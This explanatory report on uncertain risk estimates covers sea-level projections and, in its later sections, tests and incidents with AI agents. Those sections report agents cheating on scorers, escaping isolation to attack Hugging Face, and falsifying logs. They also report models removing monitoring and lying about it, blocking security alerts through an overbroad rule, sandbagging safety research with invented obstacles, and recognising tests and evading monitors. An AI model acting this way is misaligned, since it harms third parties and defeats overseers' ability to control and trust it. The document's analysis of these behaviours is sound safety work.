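*Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, lists four ways the scientists projecting sea-level rise could have handled ice flow. They could have used the existing ice-flow models with warnings attached, shown a spread of results from simpler methods, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, to publish what they could calculate and assume that ice flow would stay nearly constant. They considered the simpler methods, but the research on them was new and hadn't yet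 passed peer review.

### How readers turned the gap into a ceiling

Compared on the same basis, the top of the IPCC's range hardly changed between 2001 and 2007, while scientists became less sure about the ice. Many journalists reported that the danger had shrunk because they compared the 2007 figure of 59 cm with the 2001 figure of 88 cm. Only the 2001 figure included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice. That allowance included a small amount for faster flow in Greenland but nothing for a West Antarctic collapse, which the IPCC considered very unlikely this century. Without the allowance, the 2001 range ended at 70 cm. Rahmstorf adjusts this to the end date and 90% range used in 2007, which brings it down to about 62 cm.

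*March of the Lemmings* (Gattuso 2007), a think-tank article, complained that the media were ignoring "good news on sea levels". Its notes quote the IPCC's warning that there was no consensus about ice flow, so Gattuso had not simply overlooked the warning. Friedman's *Global Warming* quotes a news report that melting ice sheets could add another 10 to 20 cm, then puts the upper end of what might actually happen at less than a metre. The IPCC had offered the extra 20 cm only as an example, but Friedman made it part of a new upper limit.

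Treating an unmodelled process as no risk matters most to people who build coastal defences. Suppose a town builds a wall that can cope with a rise of 59 cm, and the modelled processes have a 5% chance of exceeding that. Suppose also that rapid ice loss, which the models omit, has an independent 10% chance of overwhelming the wall. The chance that the wall proves too low is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. A planner who ignores rapid ice loss would put it at 5%.

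Rahmstorf belonged to the German delegation that approved the summary. The delegation had proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers could see what the numbers covered. No other delegation supported this, and the authors said they couldn't recalculate the figures quickly enough. The proposal would have made the table more consistent, but it would have lowered the numbers slightly, and journalists might have ignored the text.

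He also pointed out that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961 to 2003 when the measured rate was 1.8 mm. The range left out some of the warming the IPCC considered possible, which he thought could add about 15 cm. He concluded that a rise of more than a metre couldn't be ruled out, though he stressed that he was not predicting one.

*The Limits of Consensus* (September 2007), by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn policymakers' attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. It compared the missing ice processes with the cloud chemistry missing from ozone models, according to extracts in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*. It also pointed out that the IPCC's authors could have surveyed experts or extrapolated from observations. A reply in the same journal, *A closer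 look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several of the paper's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

Later interviews partly support the reply. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) found in *The rapid disintegration of projections* that the IPCC authors gave no figure for West Antarctica mainly because of new observations, though the way the IPCC organised its chapters and writing teams made the problem worse. None of their interviewees mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, according to passages from the paper that Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*. But another IPCC working group did publish a range for the long-term loss from both ice sheets and stated its confidence in it, so giving a range was possible. Curry, who often criticises the IPCC, would also have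 preferred it to show all plausible scenarios, including rough calculations.

Brysse and colleagues describe a wider habit of "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, partly because they are penalised more for false alarms than for false reassurance. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out too warm for the clouds that an ozone hole requires, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. An unnamed spokesman said NASA would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

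Brysse and colleagues' evidence for a general bias is suggestive but thin, and they acknowledge that they drew on only a few studies of past projections. Sea level rose faster than the IPCC had projected in 2001, but the IPCC's first assessment had predicted too much warming. Oppenheimer co-wrote all three critical papers, and Oreskes and O'Reilly co-wrote two of them, so the papers aren't independent judgments of the 2007 decision.

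### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The IPCC's 2013 assessment put the likely sea-level rise by 2100 at 52 to 98 cm under high emissions, as *Changing impacts of Alaska-Aleutian subduction zone tsunamis in California* records. "Likely" meant a probability of at least 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that the rise would fall outside that range. The IPCC added that a collapse in Antarctica could push the rise higher, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. Someone protecting a city needs to know about outcomes outside the likely range, but few models could provide any information about them.

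Structured expert judgement is a way to fill such a gap. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists how much each ice sheet would add to sea level under two levels of warming. For each quantity, each specialist gave a median and a range they thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

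The specialists also answered test questions whose answers the organisers could check. If someone gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. An expert whose ranges contain only 8 of the answers is overconfident and gets little weight in the combined result. Very wide ranges would contain every answer but convey little, so the scoring penalises them too.

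Westaway, in *Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100*, shows the resulting distributions, which the team sampled 50,000 times. The combined judgement for both ice sheets by 2100 was:

| Global warming by 2100 | Median contribution | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

When expanding seawater and mountain glaciers were included, the experts' combined estimates gave at least a 5% chance of a total rise above 2 m at 5°C of warming. Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners consider such scenarios. For 2200, the 95th percentile from the ice sheets alone was 7.5 m.

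They also asked how strongly the different losses were linked. If two ice sheets each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss, the chance of both is 0.25% if the losses are independent, but 5% if they always coincide. Including these links raised the estimates by about 15%.

An expert may do well on test questions on measurable facts about ice and still have no insight into a collapse that nobody has observed. The same problem affects expert probabilities for AI extinction. Experts can also share a source of error. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* of the study attributes the largest losses partly to poorly understood processes such as cliff instability, and by 2019 one prominent model had already produced dramatic results from that process.

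### Putting cliffs into a model

In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published projections from an ice-sheet model that included collapsing ice cliffs. Under very high emissions, Antarctica alone contributed up to about 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100 and more than 15 m over the following centuries. The IPCC's 2007 table had shown a net ice-sheet contribution of about zero in its warmest scenario.

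The new result depended heavily on a simple rule for ice cliffs. In the model, a cliff began to fail once it stood more than 80 m above the water, and above 100 m it retreated at a maximum of 10 m a day. The rule came from limited observations of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula. Five years later, DeConto, Pollard and others lowered their projections for the same emissions to about 0.35 m by 2100 and 9 m by 2300.

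Modellers could do this because someone had named a mechanism and had a rough idea of how fast it worked. Modellers have neither for the unforeseen actions in premise A4.4 of the extinction argument.

*Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss*, which uses a model with collapsing cliffs, reviews the evidence for and against the cliff hypothesis. Supporters argue that cliff collapse explains why sea level was so high in some past warm periods, and they point to marks that iceberg keels left on the deep seabed. Opponents reply that models can reproduce those sea levels without cliff collapse, and that ice shelves may disappear too slowly to expose tall cliffs. Floating debris may also press against the glacier front and hold it up. If models with and without cliff collapse both match past sea levels, those levels do little to show which kind is right.

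### Describing a collapse without giving it a probability

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC separated the processes it understood fairly well from those it didn't. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100, but said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150. The scenario behind these higher figures, which the IPCC called a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", leads to more than 15 m by 2300.

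A storyline describes a physically possible course of events without assigning it a probability. In the Antarctic part of this storyline, strong warming melts the surface of the ice shelves, and the meltwater forces cracks open until the shelves break up. The glaciers behind them speed up and retreat into deeper basins. Tall ice cliffs appear, and they crumble faster than the flowing ice can replace them, exposing more tall cliffs behind. Each step must follow from the one before under known physics.

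Planners can use a storyline to check whether they would still have time to act. The University of Southampton's *IPCC sea-level rise scenarios not fit for purpose for high-risk coastal areas* (2015) quotes the researcher Jochen Hinkel, who explains that upgrading or replacing the barrier that protects London from floods would take 25 to 30 years, so planners need to know that they would still have options in the worst case. For example, if the sea exceeded the barrier's limit in 2070 in a storyline, they would have to start work by about 2040. They don't need a precise probability to decide which warning signs to monitor before then.

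But they do need some idea of probability to decide how much money to spend, and a storyline can make an unlikely outcome feel probable because each step makes sense. If a collapse requires four steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a chance of only about 6%. The IPCC also blurs the method by calling an outcome "low-likelihood", which is already a rough judgement of probability, even though it had little confidence in the physics that would support one.

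### Testing whether the cliffs would keep collapsing

A storyline can still be tested one step at a time. Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021), in *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*, simulated how individual cliffs deform and break, and derived a new rule for how fast they retreat. It differs from the earlier rule in both directions:

| | DeConto and Pollard's 2016 rule | Crawford and colleagues' rule |
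|---|---|---|
| Height above water at which failure begins | 80 m | 135 m |
| Speed of retreat | Up to 10 m a day | About 1 m a day near the threshold |
| Effect of greater height | No further increase above 100 m | Speed rises steeply and can far exceed 10 m a day |

The new rule makes moderate cliffs safer and very tall ones more dangerous. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice*, tested it in three ice-sheet models of Thwaites Glacier, one of the places where scientists most fear a rapid retreat. They assumed that the early steps of the storyline had already happened. In the first experiment, they removed all the floating ice at once and ran the models for 100 years. The glacier's front stayed close to where it began.

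Only a few stretches of the exposed cliff were taller than 135 m, and these broke back by no more than 6 to 7 m a day. Without the shelf, the glacier sped up by as much as 3 km a year, or about 8 m a day, which doubled its speed. Ice therefore reached the front faster than it broke off in nearly every place. The faster flow also stretched the ice and thinned it by 100 m a year or more near the front, which made the cliff shorter.

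Cliffs could be taller further inland, where the bed is more than 1,000 m below sea level. In the second experiment, the researchers forced the grounding line to retreat by 1 km a year for 50 years, removed the floating ice again and ran the models for another 20 years. Large parts of the front now stood above the threshold, but the retreat soon stopped for the same reasons. The cliffs would have had to break about 25 times as fast to start an unstoppable retreat.

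This is substantial evidence against a runaway collapse of cliffs at Thwaites this century, because the models could represent such a collapse and the experiments used conditions that favoured it. The agreement of the three models adds less than it seems to, because they all use the same rule for cliffs, even though they calculate flow somewhat differently. Crawford and colleagues called that rule conservative, meaning that it probably makes cliffs too stable and their retreat too slow. It therefore probably understates the risk of a rapid collapse, though, much as the lithium assumption behind Castle Bravo understated the bomb's yield. Morlighem and colleagues chose the fastest retreat the rule allowed, but this doesn't correct for processes the rule leaves out. The factor of 25 leaves considerable room for error, but nobody knows how large the error could be.

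The result also concerns only one of the two instabilities. Thwaites could still retreat through marine ice-sheet instability, which doesn't require collapsing cliffs and could raise the sea quickly over several centuries. Morlighem said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *'Worst-case' disaster for Antarctic ice looks less likely, study finds*, "We're not saying that we're safe." The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration also warned against complacency, though it described the most extreme predictions for this century as less likely.

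Projections of how much Antarctica will raise sea level by 2200 still differ by more than a factor of ten. According to *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025), most models give a few tens of centimetres even under very high emissions, while one that includes cliff collapse gives 5 m. That model also assumes a large warming of the ocean, so cliff collapse doesn't account for the whole difference. Most of the others leave out cliff collapse because nobody has directly observed it, so their agreement on low figures is not evidence that it won't happen.

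Scientists can also check the models against the past. DeConto and Pollard's group designed its simulations partly to explain how much ice Antarctica might have lost in the last interglacial, a warm period about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. The Ronne Ice Shelf, which is very large and lies in West Antarctica, survived that period. This counts against any model in which the shelf is lost under the same conditions, but it doesn't show whether Thwaites, on the other side of West Antarctica, survived too.

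## What tests and incidents with present AI systems show

An AI system being tested can sometimes act on the world outside the experiment, whereas glaciologists can remove an ice shelf in a simulation without moving any real ice. Kovarik and colleagues point out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false. Less direct experiments usually require building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real.

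Splitting the question into parts, as suggested for formal models, also helps with experiments. Researchers can test whether a system exploits a flawed goal or gets round a restriction without building one that could kill everyone. By the end of 2026, they had results from many such tests and from several unplanned incidents.

### Cheating on a score

Developers train many current systems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result and rewards the ones that pass. The check is a proxy for good work, so a system can also pass it by finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's solution. Researchers call this reward hacking.

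The non-profit Center for AI Safety built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often AI agents take such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Across 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% in the first comparison and 4.1% in the second, so a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the system.

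These results support premise A1, that goal specifications are imperfect. They don't show that heavy cheating is inevitable, since some systems cheat far less than others. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" is sometimes enough to control cheating.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a test of hacking skills at OpenAI turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which they analysed message logs and about 1,300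 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. On 8 July one of them, stuck on an impossible task, left a message where other agents could read it. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data.

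Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But in their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a task, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

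Agents also faked parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and where agents wrote down a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler cases. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon joined in.

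OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also reports that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which weren't running on the test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and monitoring improved this way could still miss a new attack.

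Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what that meant.

The independent investigation also had limits. It lasted six days, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it did not cover whether the agents would have done worse harm. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

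The incident is a small-scale example of the dilemma of dangerous testing. Testers remove a system's safeguards to find out the most it can do, and this makes the test riskier than ordinary use. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

### A shelved model and more disclosures

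On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original news report didn't identify the evaluations.

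The same model had become better at finishing its tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI was still investigating the cause, but if this trade-off was responsible, the case is a good example of A1, because correcting one fault in what developers reward made another worse. The case is also mildly reassuring, because the tests revealed the fault before the model reached the public.

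In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but didn't discover or disclose those two until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). If serious incidents can take that long to surface, a month with no reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

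TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two further cases from ordinary programming work. In the first, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, was copying from reference code that had no monitoring, so it removed the monitoring from the user's code. When the user asked whether it had done so, it said no. In the second, a cheaper model called GPT-6.1 Sol had an old instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It applied the instruction to automatic security alerts and blocked them.

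In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). California's attorney general sued the company the same month over at least 80 alleged incidents. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, Inc. Russia reports. We can't calculate an incident rate from that total without knowing the number of runs. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports on a British evaluation in which agents based on Anthropic's models, as well as OpenAI's, took unauthorised actions online.

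### Which premises the evidence supports

| Evidence | Premises it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on benchmarks | A1 (goals are imperfectly specified) | A loophole in a scorer is much milder than a goal that makes people an obstacle |
| The attack on Hugging Face | A1, A2 (a wrong goal gives reasons to disrupt the surroundings) and A4 (restrictions fail) | Safeguards were reduced, and people stopped the agents once they noticed |
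| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A1, and A4 weakly | Tests found the problem before release |
| Removed monitoring and blocked alerts | A4 | Both may be overly broad readings of an instruction or example |

The July attack is the most informative of these. OpenAI says some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the behaviour predicted in A2. Agents also got round their isolation by acting through other agents, tampering with records and using previously unknown security flaws, all of which are listed under A4.

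None of this tests A3, the step from disruption to extinction. Everyone survives the disruption caused by data theft, and no agent in these cases could have done anything comparable to dismantling what people need to live. An attack like this was also fairly likely whether or not AI could ever cause extinction. Its likelihood ratio is therefore high for the claim that current restrictions can fail, but much closer to 1 for the whole argument.

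Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July incident meets part of that definition. OpenAI's staff didn't constrain the agents for days because nobody there had connected the warning signs, but they could still shut the agents down.

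### What a thousand clean runs can show

The opposite kind of result, a test in which nothing goes wrong, needs just as much care. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p, find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

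p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A system that failed more often than that would have produced at least one failure in over 95% of tests of that length.

A limit of 0.3% still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need 3 billion runs without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion. This is the same kind of problem as in Weinberg's mouse example. It is manageable for minor faults, since a developer can tolerate some and correct them, but not for a catastrophe that must never happen.

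The runs also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Testers who run each of 25 scenarios 40 times have 1,000 runs, but if the scenario largely determines how the system behaves, the repeats add little. The test is then closer to 25 trials than to 1,000, and the limit is about 12%.

Interactions between agents cause a bigger problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an isolated agent has a 1 in 20,000 chance of setting up a message board that hundreds of others will then join. Testers who run 1,000 agents one at a time have a 95% chance of seeing no board. If a company launches 20,000 agents together, there is a 63% chance that at least one board appears. The limit from the individual tests would be correct for single agents, but testers could infer almost nothing from it about how the group would behave.

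The limit also doesn't carry over to new conditions. In the July investigation, OpenAI found that the setup could change the rate of misbehaviour more than 100-fold. If a system had 1,000 clean runs in the safer setup and its misbehaviour rate was 100 times higher in the other, it could misbehave in up to 30% of runs there and still be consistent with the test results.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist when they gave it safety research. They then compared its performance on matched programming tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown no such gap, so further tests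 on Sol would not have revealed the problem in Astra.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that Astra treats such tasks as suspect but doesn't openly refuse them. The result matters either way, because the monitors hadn't flagged the behaviour and developers increasingly use AI systems in AI safety research.

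### When a system recognises the test

Even a test under realistic conditions can mislead if the system recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave well only during tests. This ability to recognise tests is known as evaluation awareness.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, measured how often models took covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task, and reports problems in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Training against covert actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But covert actions became rarer when the model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from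 the model recognising the test.

Test recognition can greatly raise the upper limit given by the rule of three. If a system always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs it doesn't recognise as tests are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose it recognises 80% of 1,000 clean runs as tests. That leaves 200 informative runs, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If it recognises every run as a test, the results set no upper limit.

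AI models could realistically recognise a large share of safety tests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen ran six models on a safety test and on similar situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. These figures probably understate how often models recognise a test, because a model may use a clue that it is being tested without writing it down.

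But the models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, with a success rate between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly identified the purpose of the test, but in 22.8% of those where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. The attempts with correct identifications may have involved easier cases, so this comparison doesn't establish that identifying the purpose raised the success rate. Hsu and Arnesen also say that their matching of test and real cases is approximate.

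Evaluation awareness makes both good and bad test results less informative, so a bad result needs as much checking as a good one. OpenAI says that each generation of its models recognises tests more easily, for example from inconsistencies in simulated tools. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

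One of the most reassuring results so far comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports the figure in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, and lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. The comparison also depends on the monitors detecting misbehaviour equally well in both models. If they caught 80% of it in Sol and 40% in Astra, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

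Those percentages are invented, but the worry is real. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors, though mostly when testers instructed them to. The system card, as quoted by Transformer, also says that if the model covertly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that a model faking good behaviour could pass many of the published tests. That is true, but it isn't evidence that Astra is faking, and such tests may still catch ordinary carelessness.

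OpenAI has responded by combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI auditors that search for failures. The auditors found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Such audits are better at proving that a fault exists than at ruling one out. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that they also don't show how common a problem is, because the result depends on the auditors' access and computing power.

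### From present systems to stronger ones

There is a good case for studying present AI systems to learn about future ones. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, lists four reasons why safety tests can mislead. One, which he calls the lab mice problem, is that AI systems then weren't capable enough to show the behaviour that worried him most, such as deceiving their supervisors. He expected this problem to be temporary, and it has largely gone away. Some systems now misreport their actions and tamper with records, so researchers can study what makes this more or less likely.

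People predicted these behaviours before they appeared. Mazeika says the danger of training models to evade their monitors was mainly theoretical until recently. A theory that correctly predicts surprising things deserves more trust, but the later steps of the extinction argument depend on separate predictions that nobody has tested. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. If she is right, it would be reckless to ignore the evidence from present systems while waiting for better evidence.

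Karnofsky's other three reasons still apply. First, it is hard to tell a system that behaves well from one that is good at appearing to. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who doped for years while seeming clean. The second, the King Lear problem, is harder to solve. Lear gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him while he had power over them and turned on him once he had none. Similarly, a system might behave well as long as people can modify it or shut it down, and testers can't safely give it real power over people to see whether its behaviour changes. Third, systems far more capable than people might act in ways that nobody knows how to test for.

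Extrapolation can also exaggerate the danger. Several of the 2026 failures involved mistakes. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they were wrong about the scorer, and GPT-6.1 Sol blocked security alerts because it applied a rule about messages too broadly. A more capable system might make fewer such mistakes, although those it made might do more damage. Developers can improve training too, as the low cheating rates of some recent models suggest.

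Failures are a better guide to future systems than tests that find no problems. The July attack shows that agents can escape isolation that their developers had tested, and it would take a specific reason to think more capable agents couldn't. A test that finds no problems shows much less about a stronger model, because it covers only the system and conditions tested. Neither gives a failure rate that anyone can safely apply to the next generation of systems.

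### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments and companies have to act before researchers can settle these questions. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025, calls this the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and it may even be too late to reduce the risk. Similar reasoning applied to CFCs, because an unnecessary ban would have been easier to reverse than the damage to the ozone layer from waiting.

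The review describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears, or they can require developers to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the second approach, except that the company set the standard and judged the result itself. Outside researchers could make these judgements more credible. OpenAI has since given METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to internal models and training data in a pilot programme, although Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

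Measures that depend on new evidence work only if someone recognises it. At OpenAI, the first signs of agents communicating without permission appeared more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. After the incident, the company gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

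## Disputes over estimating AI extinction risk

A government that has to act before it has conclusive evidence may ask experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Experts have no accepted model for calculating this probability, so most published estimates are personal judgements. The estimates vary widely, and people disagree about whether they should influence policy at all.

### The estimates and what they cover

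In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months, AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in forecasting methods that work well for geopolitical events) estimated risks and tried to persuade each other. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Few participants changed their minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, found almost no quantitative models in the participants' written reasons.

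In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

Estimates of AI extinction risk reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and gave his own estimate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, for a blunder or for fear marketing. But prominent people in AI had given similar estimates for years.

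| Who | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
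| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | Extinction from AI | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These figures estimate different things. Amodei's may include outcomes that everyone survives. Hubinger's covers ten years, while the tournament's cover nearly eighty. The experts' median of 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade if spread evenly over that time, so Hubinger's figure is more than 25 times as high.

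People also read the same number in different ways. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

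Survey results may also be skewed, because the people who answer can differ from those who don't. If a fifth of researchers are worried about extinction, and they are three times as likely to reply as the others, they will make up 43% of respondents.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using AI extinction probabilities in public policy. They argue that when a government limits people's freedom, it owes them reasons they can examine, especially if the limits harm some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from such models.

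The most familiar way to justify a probability is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main uncertainties.

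A good theory can make up for a lack of recorded cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. No accepted theory links progress in AI to extinction. The formal theorems about misaligned agents don't provide one, because they don't establish how probable their assumptions are.

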